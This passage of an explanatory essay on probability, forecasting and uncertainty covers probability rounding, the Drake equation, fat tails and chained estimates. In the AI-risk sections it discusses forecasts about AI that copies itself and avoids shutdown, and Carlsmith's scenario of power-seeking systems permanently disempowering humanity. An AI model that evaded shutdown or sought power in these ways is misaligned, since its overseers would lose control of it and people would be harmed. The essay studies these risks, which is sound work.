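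They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.4², or 0.16, if the event happens and 0.6², or 0.36, if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. They then divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and calculated the scores again. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge that", which imply only that a claim is probably true. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, which analysts often use as if they were probabilities. Seven bins correspond to official lists of terms running from "remote" to "almost certain". The table gives the average percentage by which rounding increased the error:

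| Forecasters | Seven bins (official 2015 terms) | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7 | 1.9 | 11.8 | 31.4 |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| Trained groups | 0.8 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 48.6 |
| Superforecasters | 6.1 | 40.4 | 236.1 | 562.0 |

The figures for superforecasters, here the top 2 percent in each year, look enormous partly because their errors were so small before rounding. Someone who gives 2 percent to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7 percent raises the score to 0.0049, about twelve times as large but still tiny. On the median question, superforecasters' losses were smaller, at 10 percent when forecasts were rounded into seven equal bins and 142 percent with two.

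Most people, then, lose little accuracy on average by using only seven terms for probability, but the rounding can still lead to a bad decision. With seven equal bins, every forecast from about 14 to 29 percent becomes 21 percent. A minister who would buy a precaution only if the risk was at least 20 percent would therefore buy it even if her adviser's real estimate was 15 percent.

The results are mixed for low probabilities, which matter most for catastrophes. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. That fits the results for superforecasters, whose average error on forecasts below about 14 percent rose by 86 percent when Friedman and colleagues rounded their forecasts into seven equal bins. Among all forecasters, the average error on these forecasts rose by 3.4 percent, but the median change was a slight improvement.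 Under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median. Apparently, many ordinary forecasters had given probabilities too close to zero, and rounding raised them. An exact figure of 0.3 percent is therefore more believable from someone with a good record than from someone without one.

Numeracy and education did not predict how finely a person could usefully divide the probability scale once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill. An hour of training in probability and working in a team, both assigned at random, did help people make finer distinctions. The average forecast came 76 days before the question closed, so the study can't show whether the difference between 10 and 12 percent is meaningful in a forecast for 2100.

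### Can people predict their own revisions?

An expected revision is itself a forecast, and people may be bad at making it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for a version of this forecast in April and May 2023. The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and another eleven were concerned about it, most of them AI safety researchers. They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

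Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, debated and looked for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would move their estimates. For each crux, they gave the probability that the answer would be yes and their estimate of the risk if it was. The researchers then used the averaging rule to calculate the estimate if the answer was no. In their example, Alice puts the risk at 20 percent. She gives a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she would put the risk at 28 percent. If it doesn't, her estimate must be (20 − 0.35 × 28)/0.65, or 15.7 percent.

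Some answers broke the rule by implying a negative probability. The researchers asked those participants to try again, and in the end only 6 of 647 sets of answers failed. This shows that people can, with some help, make their expected revisions consistent, but not that the revisions are accurate.

People mostly expected small revisions. The most promising question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Settling it was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Expected revisions are small partly because a sceptic at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later going above 1 percent, since 10 percent of 1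 percent is already 0.1 percent.

Individual answers varied much more. One sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.02 to 5 percent if AI showed these abilities. A concerned participant would have lowered theirs from 60 to 3 percent, reasoning that a system this capable would probably reveal its abilities only if it was safe. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk. They apparently found it easier to imagine being persuaded than to name the evidence that would persuade them.

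Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate a "value of information" for each crux, but it measures how far a belief is expected to move rather than how much a decision would improve. In their example of a good crux, someone puts the risk at 25 percent, and the answer has a 20 percent chance of lowering that estimate to 6.2 percent and an 80 percent chance of raising it to 29.7 percent. In the precaution example, this person's expected loss would drop from 20 to 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 20 = 17.2, so the answer is worth 2.8. It would be worth nothing to someone whose threshold was below 6 percent. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. On that view, even settling the dispute between the two groups might not change what governments should do.

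The participants' actual revisions during the project were also modest. The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. This would look suspicious if each had expected to move up or down by equal amounts, but three of the six cited the same surprise, that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Nobody had recorded how far participants expected to move in those eight weeks, so the project can't show whether they would have predicted their revisions correctly.

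A better test will be possible once most of the cruxes are settled, which the Forecasting Research Institute expects in 2030. Researchers could then compare the participants' new estimates with the ones they said they would hold. Meanwhile, the institute has begun to track how a larger panel's views change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats a question that the panel first answered in summer 2025. Repeating a question shows how much people's answers change, but testing whether they can predict this also requires asking them beforehand.

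Psychologists have some evidence that people would underestimate how far new information would move their estimates. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments in which people who merely supposed that something was true changed their other judgements less than people who learned that it was. If the same is true of forecasts about catastrophes, someone who says "30 percent, and I might move by 5 points" should expect to move by more.

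## Uncertain rates and the Fermi paradox

The average probability is enough for a choice about an event that can happen only once. But many risks recur, and the same unknown rate then applies every year or at every reactor. Two people with the same average probability for next year can therefore disagree widely about the next century.

### One unknown rate over a century

Suppose an analyst knows that a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of ending civilization in any given year. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.99 to the power of 100, which is 37 percent. A colleague thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent. Her average is also 1 percent, but civilization has a 90 percent chance of lasting the century at the lower risk and a 15 percent chance at the higher one, so her overall estimate of the chance of survival is 53 percent.

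| Years | Survival with a known risk of 1 percent a year | Survival with an even split between 0.1 and 1.9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 percent | 99 percent |
| 10 | 90.4 percent | 90.8 percent |
| 50 | 61 percent | 67 percent |
| 100 | 37 percent | 53 percent |
| 500 | 0.7 percent | 30 percent |

The colleague's figure falls more slowly because a civilization that lasts a long time probably had the lower risk all along. If a century passes safely, she should raise her credence in the lower risk from 50 to 86 percent, which reduces her estimate of the following year's risk from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. The analyst's estimate stays at 1 percent because he or she already knows the rate.

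The general rule is *Jensen's inequality*, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. It concerns *convex* functions, whose graphs curve upwards, so that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. For a convex function f and an uncertain quantity X,

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

where E stands for the average, weighted by how credible each value is. In words, the average of the results is at least as large as the result for the average. Survival over a century is f(p) = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is convex. Putting the average risk into this formula gives 37 percent, and averaging the formula's results gives 53. If the graph curves downwards, the inequality points the other way, and if it is a straight line, the two sides are equal. The expected loss from a single event is a straight line in its probability, which is why the spread dropped out of the earlier calculation.

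Whether the spread matters therefore depends on what the decision maker cares about. Suppose the 1 percent is the yearly chance of a serious reactor accident that the country would survive. Both estimates imply an average of one accident per century, so an insurer that pays the same amount each time needs only the average. A government that wants to avoid any accident for a century has a 63 percent chance of failing if the rate is known to be 1 percent, but a 47 percent chance under the even split.

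The spread also changes how much a precaution helps. A treaty that halved the yearly risk of the end of civilization, whatever that risk is, would raise the chance of surviving the century from 37 to 61 percent with the known rate, a gain of 24 points. With the even split, the chance would rise from 53 to 67 percent, a gain of 14 points, so a minister who worked from the average rate would overestimate the treaty's benefit.

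### The Drake equation

The best-known case of this error concerns extraterrestrial civilizations. Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. The Galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so even a small chance of a civilization at each one seems to imply many civilizations, some of which should have had time to reach the Earth or send a signal. Astronomers have found no sign of any, a conflict known as the *Fermi paradox*.

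In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down a formula for N, the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that others could detect:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

| Factor | Meaning | Range in the 2018 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars that form in the Galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| fp | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
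| fl | Share of habitable planets on which life arises | Almost 0 to 1 |
| fi | Share of those on which intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

*A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos, 2013) compares the Drake equation to the formula for radioactive atoms. The first six factors give the rate at which new civilizations appear, and multiplying that rate by their lifetime gives N, the number that exist at any moment. If one appears every thousand years and lasts ten thousand, ten exist at a time. N can also be below 1, which means that the time between one civilization appearing and the next is longer than a civilization lasts.

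For decades, only the first factor in the Drake equation came from observation, and people guessed the rest. Prantzos lists estimates from the early 1960s of one and two million civilizations alongside others below a hundred, and calls the exercise rather meaningless as a way of finding N, the number of civilizations. Nearly everyone who tried it still used a single number for each factor.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from treating uncertain numbers as certain. People multiply single estimates for the seven terms of the Drake equation, then are astonished that we see no sign of other civilizations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replaced the single estimates with distributions, a method other writers have since tried on AI risk.

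### A toy galaxy with nine factors

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a simple version of the argument in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), in which God flips a coin and makes ten billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average number of civilizations is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none, because that happens half the time.

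Sandberg and colleagues use a less extreme example. The probability that a civilization arises at a star is the product of nine factors, each independently and uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2. The best single guess for each factor is 0.1, so the product of the guesses is one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would produce 100 civilizations on average, and the probability that it produced none would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

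When they ran a Monte Carlo simulation instead, the galaxy came out empty 21.45 percent of the time.

The average number of civilizations is 100 in both calculations, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. But the distribution is very lopsided, with about 82 percent of draws giving fewer than 100 civilizations and half giving fewer than nine. A small number of draws with very high counts raise the average. If all nine factors are near 0.2, for example, there are about 51,000 civilizations. Two or three very low factors are enough to bring the expected number below one.

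The gap between the two answers is Jensen's inequality again. If N is the expected number of civilizations for one particular set of factors, the probability of an empty galaxy is very close to e⁻ᴺ, which is convex. Using the average of N gives

e^(−E[N]) = e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

while averaging over the possible values of N gives

E[e⁻ᴺ] ≈ 0.21

The unknown factors correspond to the unknown yearly risk, and the 100 billion stars to the hundred years. All the stars share the same factors, so if the factors are low, probably none of the stars will produce a civilization. Using a single guess for each factor leaves out that possibility, because it treats the stars as 100 billion separate chances at a known rate.

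### Two estimates with real inputs

Sandberg and colleagues applied the method to the Drake equation in two ways. In the first, they collected dozens of published estimates of N, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million, and split each into its factors. They then drew one published value for each factor, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The results include combinations of values that nobody had published but that are possible according to the literature as a whole.

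The average of these mixed estimates was 53 million civilizations and the median was 100. But 30 percent of the estimates were below 1, which the authors treat as being alone in the Galaxy. (There is still a fair chance of other civilizations when N is 0.9, but they found that allowing for this changes the total by only about 1 percent.) That 30 percent includes the 10 percent of estimates in which N was below 10⁻¹⁰, low enough for humanity to be alone in the observable universe. Of the original published estimates, 64 percent were above 100, so most of the people who made them should have found the silence almost impossible.

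Published guesses may be skewed towards optimism if people who think aliens unlikely seldom estimate their number. The guesses can also all leave out the same considerations, as models do. The second analysis therefore used the ranges in the table above, which reflect the authors' own view of the science. For every factor except fl, it used a *log-uniform* distribution, which gives equal weight to each tenfold interval in the range.

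| | Resampled literature | The authors' distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Average N | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median N | 100 | 0.32 |
| Alone in the Galaxy (N below 1) | 30 percent | 52 percent |
| Alone in the observable universe (N below 10⁻¹⁰) | 10 percent | 38 percent |

In the second analysis, the average number of civilizations in the galaxy is 27 million, but there is a better than even chance that ours is the only one. Reporting only the average would leave out that chance.

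### Updating on the silence

All these figures describe what a person should have expected before looking at the sky. Looking calls for a further step. By Bayes' rule, each value of N loses weight in proportion to how improbable it makes the silence. The size of the change depends on what exactly astronomers have failed to see, and Sandberg and colleagues tried four descriptions of it:

| Observation | Average N afterwards | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
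|---|---|---|---|
| No signal from 1,000 sampled stars | 2.5 million | 53 percent | 39 percent |
| No civilization within about 60 light years | 78,000 | 57 percent | 42 percent |
| No sign of galaxy-wide engineering in a survey of other galaxies | 19 million | 66 percent | 54 percent |
| No settlers have ever reached our part of the Galaxy | 0.072 | 99.6 percent | 85 percent |

Finding no signals from a thousand stars is weak evidence because it makes only very crowded galaxies less likely. If there were three million civilizations among 300 billion stars, only one star in 100,000 would have one, and a sample of a thousand would miss them all 99 percent of the time. The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence, since most estimates of the time needed to settle the Galaxy are around ten million years, a small part of its age. But updating on that absence assumes that interstellar travel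 is practical and that some civilizations choose it. The authors also admit that settlement fits badly into an equation that describes a steady state. The 99.6 percent figure is therefore the least secure in the table.

In the reanalysis, the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare. It is only weak evidence for some writers' view that civilizations destroy themselves soon after they learn to send signals, which would raise the estimated risk of human extinction. Taking the silence into account changes the factor with the widest distribution most. The median share of habitable planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the observation, while the median lifetime of a civilization falls by a factor of about two at most. These conclusions about the silence would change if the uncertainty about the earlier factors covered less than seven orders of magnitude (factors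 of ten), or if scientists were radically unsure whether intelligent species become detectable.

### How much depends on the origin of life

Everything so far depends on the distribution that Sandberg and colleagues use for the origin of life. It covers the expected number of times that life arises on a habitable planet. The distribution has a median of 1 and is *log-normal*, meaning that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. Its standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, so about a sixth of the probability lies below one origin of life per 10⁵⁰ habitable planets.

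"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" combines several sources of uncertainty about how often life begins. The time available for life to begin could vary by three orders of magnitude. The volume of suitable chemicals could vary by twenty or more, since the reactions may need a thin warm film instead of a whole ocean. The rate of the reactions is the least certain. If a medium-sized protein had to find its shape by random search, it would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the present age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do, but there was no evolution before life began. The paper estimates a total uncertainty of at least 200 orders of magnitude, measured from two standard deviations below the median to two above.

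The argument makes a very low rate believable, but it doesn't measure how believable. An unknown chemical shortcut could make life easy, and the calculation about random search says nothing about how likely such a shortcut is. The two results also differ in how much they need the width. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, reran the model and got 48 percent for the Galaxy and 26 percent for the observable universe, instead of 52 and 38. They probably entered the standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, which amounts to about 22 orders of magnitude, because that width gives almost exactly their figures. Rough calculations extend the comparison to narrower distributions:

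| Standard deviation for the origin of life | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 orders of magnitude | 52 percent | 38 percent |
| 22 | 48 percent | 26 percent |
| 10 | about 40 percent | about 10 percent |
| 5 | about 30 percent | about 1 percent |

A sceptic could go further and treat the origin of life like the evolution of intelligence, with a log-uniform range from 0.001 to 1. The chance of an empty galaxy would still be about 26 percent, but an empty universe would be impossible, because N would be 10⁻⁸ even with every factor at its lowest value. An empty galaxy should therefore not surprise almost anyone who admits to being unsure about the factors. The claim about the whole observable universe depends on a long tail of very low values for the origin of life, and accepting that tail is a judgement about chemistry.

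In the paper's own tests, uncertainty about the origin of life alone still gives a 41 percent chance of an empty galaxy and a 32 percent chance of an empty universe, even with every other factor fixed at its most optimistic published value. Raising the median rate by ten orders of magnitude makes little difference, because the standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude.

Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, had already tried to find a distribution that assumes less about chemistry. The physicist Max Tegmark had proposed giving equal weight to every order of magnitude of the probability that intelligence evolves on a planet. We can observe a region with about 10²¹ suitable planets, so another intelligence exists there only if that probability lies in the top 21 orders of magnitude, and it could be hundreds of orders of magnitude lower.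 Lacki objects that this distribution needs a lower limit. If physics sets the limit, there could be about 10¹²² orders of magnitude, and the initial probability that another intelligence exists in that region would be about 10⁻¹²². No evidence could then convince someone who held this distribution that one exists, because they would always consider a faulty telescope or a hallucination more probable.

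He starts instead from the number of conditions that intelligence requires. If each has a probability of one half, the probability of meeting all of them is about one in a thousand for ten conditions and about 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred. People are unsure even of the order of magnitude of the number of conditions, so he spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of that number, which makes it roughly even over the logarithm of the logarithm of the probability of meeting them all. This gives an 18 percent chance that other intelligent life exists in the observable universe, and other assumptions give 1.4 to 47 percent. The corresponding figure from Sandberg and colleagues' distributions is about 62 percent. Both approaches leave an empty universe quite possible, but how probable it is depends mostly on the choice of distribution.

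### Factors that move together

The reanalysis treats the factors as independent, but they may not be. A universe whose chemistry makes life easy might also make intelligence easy. In the toy galaxy, dependence would be most extreme if all nine factors always equaled one another. The average number of civilizations would then rise from 100 to 5,120, and the chance of an empty galaxy from 21 to 28 percent. This dependence makes both empty and crowded galaxies more likely, so in this example it strengthens the argument against single guesses.

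It can distort conclusions about individual factors more severely. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) examines the claim that finding life elsewhere would be bad news. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that something must stop nearly all planets from producing a civilization visible across the universe. If primitive life is common, the obstacle is more likely to come later, and humanity may not have passed it yet.

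The analysis uses three unknown probabilities: that a planet develops primitive life, that such life reaches the human level, and that a species like ours goes on to become visible across the universe. If their distributions are independent, whether uniform or log-uniform, discovering primitive life on one planet lowers the expected value of the third probability, as Hanson and Bostrom said. When Verendel and Häggström make all three probabilities equal, the discovery raises it instead, because evidence that the first probability is high is then also evidence that the other two are. They consider perfect correlation too extreme, but use it to show that whether the expected value rises or falls depends on an assumption nobody can check.

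Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge this result. They tested two physical causes of correlation, life spreading from planet to planet and bursts of radiation that sterilize many planets at once, and found modest effects. Neither test addresses the worry that the universe may be generally favorable to life. That worry concerns what people know about the factors, and it would remain even if no planet ever affected another.

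### Counting our own existence

The most important replies since 2018 concern evidence that the reanalysis leaves out, which is that one civilization exists. The physicist Brandon Carter argued for leaving it out because nobody can observe a planet on which they failed to evolve. Anyone who asks whether life is common or rare will find life around them in either case, so finding it doesn't help them answer the question.

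Baak and Snoek side with the physicist Daniel Whitmire, who rejects this reasoning. A long run of heads counts against a coin being fair, even though it has already happened, because the evidence depends on how probable the run was before the tosses. Baak and Snoek likewise ask how probable it was, before life began on the Earth, that at least one civilization would arise. This probability is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe. It falls to 5 percent when n is 0.051, and they discard all lower values of n. In their version of the model, this reduces the chance of being alone in the observable universe from 26 to 2.4 percent, but the chance of being alone in the Galaxy only from 48 to 32 percent.

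A person can watch a coin land tails, but no one could observe a universe without intelligent life. Carter thought this difference decisive, and the comparison with the coin leaves it out. The limit of 0.051 also counts only the universe that telescopes can in principle see. Lacki points out that in an infinite universe intelligent life is certain to arise somewhere, however improbable it is on any one planet. If space goes on far enough beyond the visible part, some civilization was certain to exist, and its existence gives no such limit. Baak and Snoek say that their result depends on accepting our existence as evidence, and that philosophers and statisticians still dispute this.

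A stronger form of the reply uses the *self-indication assumption*, a rule that gives more weight to a hypothesis the more observers like oneself it implies. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) illustrates the rule with three hypotheses: that civilizations arise at one star in 10¹⁰, one in 10²⁰ or one in 10³⁰. The observable universe has about 10²² stars. The first hypothesis implies a trillion civilizations, some of which would surely have reached us by now. The second implies about a hundred, few and distant enough that we could have missed them. The second hypothesis also implies ten billion times as many people in our position as the third does, so the rule favours it over the third by that factor.

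Finnveden then applied the rule to a pessimistic version of the 2018 distributions, with a median of one origin of life per 10¹⁰⁰ planets. The result was still narrow, with a median chance of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ that a planet produces a civilization that spreads between galaxies. On average, other civilizations would already have taken 95 percent of the space that travellers from Earth could reach. The silence removes the high values and the self-indication assumption removes the low ones, so the shape of the starting distribution has little effect on the result.

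Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, gets a similar result from a log-uniform distribution for the rate at which expanding civilizations appear. The probability that at least one is in principle visible from the Earth is 1 − v³/c³, where v is the speed at which they expand and c is the speed of light. The formula has no term for the original uncertainty about the rate. If civilizations expand at half the speed of light, the probability is 87.5 percent.

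These replies accept carrying the whole distribution through the calculation instead of its average. They disagree with Sandberg and colleagues about which evidence to update it with afterwards, and this changes the chance of an empty universe from 38 percent to almost zero. More telescopes may not settle the disagreement soon, because it is about a rule of inference.

*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) reaches the original conclusion about silence with a newer, different model. It calculates the chance that a signal would have reached the Earth during the roughly 65 years in which people have been able to detect one. In the model, a planet moves at random between four stages, from no life to a "Space Age", and must be in the last stage at the right time for its signal to arrive in that period. Across a wide range of inputs, the median chance of contact is below 42 percent.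 It is below 6 percent if life elsewhere needs about 4.5 billion years to reach the Space Age, as it did here.

But someone who wants her overall probability of contact needs the average over the inputs, and a few favourable combinations can raise the average well above the median. The average could be just under 71 percent if the median is 42 percent, and just under 53 percent if the median is 6 percent. Even then, the probability of silence would be about 29 or 47 percent, too high for silence to be a paradox.

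### When a single number hides danger

In the examples so far, ignoring the spread made the future look busier or more dangerous than it should. The same mistake can make a danger look negligible when the convex function gives the probability of disaster rather than the probability of safety.

Suppose a disaster happens if some quantity, such as the height of a flood above its usual level, exceeds 4 units. If the quantity follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation known to be 1, the chance of disaster is about 3 in 100,000. Now suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, so its average is still 1. A disaster is practically impossible with the smaller value, but its chance is nearly 4 in 1,000 with the larger one. The overall chance is therefore about 2 in 1,000, which is 60 times the chance when the standard deviation is known to be 1.

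In practice, people estimate the spread from data, and a short record leaves many values possible. Averaging bell curves over the possible spreads gives a *Student t distribution*, which has *fat tails*, meaning that extreme values are much less rare than under a bell curve. With 4 degrees of freedom, roughly what five measurements provide, the chance of exceeding 4 is about 8 in 1,000, some 250 times the chance under a bell curve, although the two graphs look similar near the middle.

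The economist Martin Weitzman used this effect in an argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Nobody knows how much the planet will warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles, or how much damage extreme warming would do, and there are few past observations of either. Weitzman reasoned that people who learn about such extremes from limited data should end up with fat-tailed probability distributions. He combined these with a standard assumption in economics, that an extra unit of consumption is worth more the poorer people are, and that its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

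Let y be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's. In the usual formula, the value of one extra unit of consumption is e^(−ηy), where η measures aversion to risk and is often about 2. Between y = −10 and y = −20, the density of a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom falls by a factor of about 30, but the value of an extra unit rises by a factor of 485 million. Outcomes further into the tail therefore add more to the average value, which is infinite. Under a bell curve with a known spread, the probabilities shrink fast enough to keep the average finite. Taken literally, the result means that people today should give up almost any amount to pass on one certain unit of consumption to that future. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem".

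He did not take the infinity literally. It disappears if consumption can't fall below some minimum, or if the loss of civilization has a large but finite value. He answered this objection by saying that the result then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit, and that ordinary cost-benefit studies of climate policy, which assume thin tails and moderate damages, conceal this choice.

William Nordhaus, whose models are among the studies Weitzman had in mind, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He showed that the theorem requires both a fat tail and the assumption that the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption nears zero. He argued that this assumption is unreasonable because it implies that people would spend nearly everything they have to remove the tiniest chance of total ruin from any source, and nobody does. Nordhaus also thought that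 societies could learn about extreme warming as it developed and change course, which is another form of the value of waiting. His point about learning is weaker for climate than for many other risks because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and warming lags behind emissions.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck also rejects the unlimited value. He finds that if the value of an extra unit of consumption has a ceiling, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then sometimes justify spending more on cutting emissions than a fat-tailed one, because a moderately high chance of severe damage may matter more than a remote chance of ruin. A government therefore can't decide how much to spend just from knowing that the tail is fat. It also needs to know how likely severe but survivable warming is, and to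 judge how bad the worst outcomes would be.

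## Multiplying best guesses along a chain of steps

Many analysts estimate the probability of a catastrophe by listing steps that must all occur, giving each a probability and multiplying, much as Drake did to estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy. Doubts about the steps combine in ways that are hard to judge without calculating. Two analysts with the same average probability for every step can reach answers that differ by a factor of 17.

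### Six uncertain steps

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps. An analyst thinks that each step, once the earlier ones have happened, has a chance of either 10 or 90 percent, and she finds the two values equally credible. Suppose also that the values are independent, so that learning one would tell her nothing about the others. She is then in the position of someone who has flipped six coins without looking, and there are 64 equally likely combinations:

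| Steps at 90 percent | Combinations out of 64 | Probability of catastrophe | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53 percent | 53 percent |
| 5 | 6 | 5.9 percent | 35 percent |
| 4 | 15 | 0.66 percent | 10 percent |
| 3 | 20 | 0.07 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 0 to 2 | 22 | 0.008 percent or less | 0.1 percent |

The average over all 64 combinations is 1.6 percent, but the median is 0.07 percent. The probability of catastrophe is below 1 percent in 57 of the combinations. More than half of the average comes from the single combination in which all six steps are probable.

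Now suppose that one hidden fact, such as the competence of the safety authorities, determines all six values. Either every step has a 10 percent chance, which makes the probability of catastrophe one in a million, or every step has a 90 percent chance, which makes it 53 percent. The average probability of catastrophe is now 26.6 percent, although the average for each step is still 50 percent.

### Which averages can be multiplied

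Let one step have possible values p₁, p₂ and so on with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and let another have values q₁, q₂ and so on with weights v₁, v₂ and so on. If the steps are independent, the pair pᵢ and qⱼ has weight wᵢvⱼ, and the average of the product splits into two factors:

E[pq] = Σ wᵢvⱼpᵢqⱼ = (Σ wᵢpᵢ) × (Σ vⱼqⱼ) = E[p] × E[q]

The same argument covers any number of steps, so an analyst who wants only the expected probability of the catastrophe can multiply the averages without running a simulation. In the example, 0.5⁶ rounds to the 1.6 percent in the table.

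If the steps are not independent, the formula gains a term:

E[pq] = E[p] × E[q] + Cov(p, q)

The last term is the *covariance*, which is the average product of the two values' differences from their own averages. It is positive if the two values tend to be high or low together. When two steps are each equally likely to be at 10 or 90 percent, each value is 40 points from its average. If the two always match, the covariance is 0.16 and the expected product is 41 percent instead of 25. If one is always high when the other is low, the covariance is −0.16 and the expected product is 9 percent.

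Medians and most likely values don't follow these rules, yet people often mean one of them by a "best guess", so multiplying best guesses can badly understate or overstate a risk. Suppose a chain has six independent steps, and the estimate for each puts 60 percent weight on a probability of 10 percent and 40 percent weight on a probability of 90 percent. The most likely value and the median are both 10 percent, and multiplying six of them gives one in a million. The average is 42 percent, and multiplying six of those gives 0.55 percent, which is 5,500 times as high. If the weights are swapped, the best guesses multiply to 53 percent and the averages to 3.8 percent.

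Combining the ends of ranges also requires care. In the main example, multiplying all the low ends and then all the high ends gives a range from one in a million to 53 percent. Each of these extremes has only one chance in 64 of being right if the steps are independent, but one chance in two if they are perfectly correlated.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known chain of this kind for AI in April 2021, in his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and persuasion, and that make plans with an understanding of what power would let them do. A system is *misaligned*, in the sense that matters here, if it would seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. Each figure assumes that the premises above it are true:

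| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's credence in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65 percent |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80 percent |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40 percent |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65 percent |
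| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent |
| **Product** | **about 5 percent** |

Carlsmith asked readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. His own central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Multiplying low figures for every premise gave him about 1 percent, and multiplying high figures gave about 40 percent. Drawing values at random from ranges narrowed this spread somewhat, but he noted that this method also missed some of the correlations between premises.

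In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Modest changes to them would be enough to reach 10 percent, for example 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46 percent for the first five premises with the last one unchanged. Someone who is now certain of the first premise can drop it, and the other five original figures multiply to 7.9 percent. But if the pace of progress since 2021 is also evidence about the later premises, those figures need revising too.

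### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for the mistake of arguing that something is improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying their probabilities. Carlsmith discusses three ways he might have made this mistake in his own calculation.

One problem is that people don't really imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The linked version of the six-step example shows how much this can matter. The first step has a probability of 50 percent. If it occurs, the analyst's credence that the steps are all probable rises from 50 to 90 percent. The second step then has a probability of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82 percent, the third has 89 percent, and the later ones have about 90 percent each. Multiplying these six probabilities gives the correct answer, 26.6 percent, whereas leaving every step at 50 percent gives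 1.6 percent.

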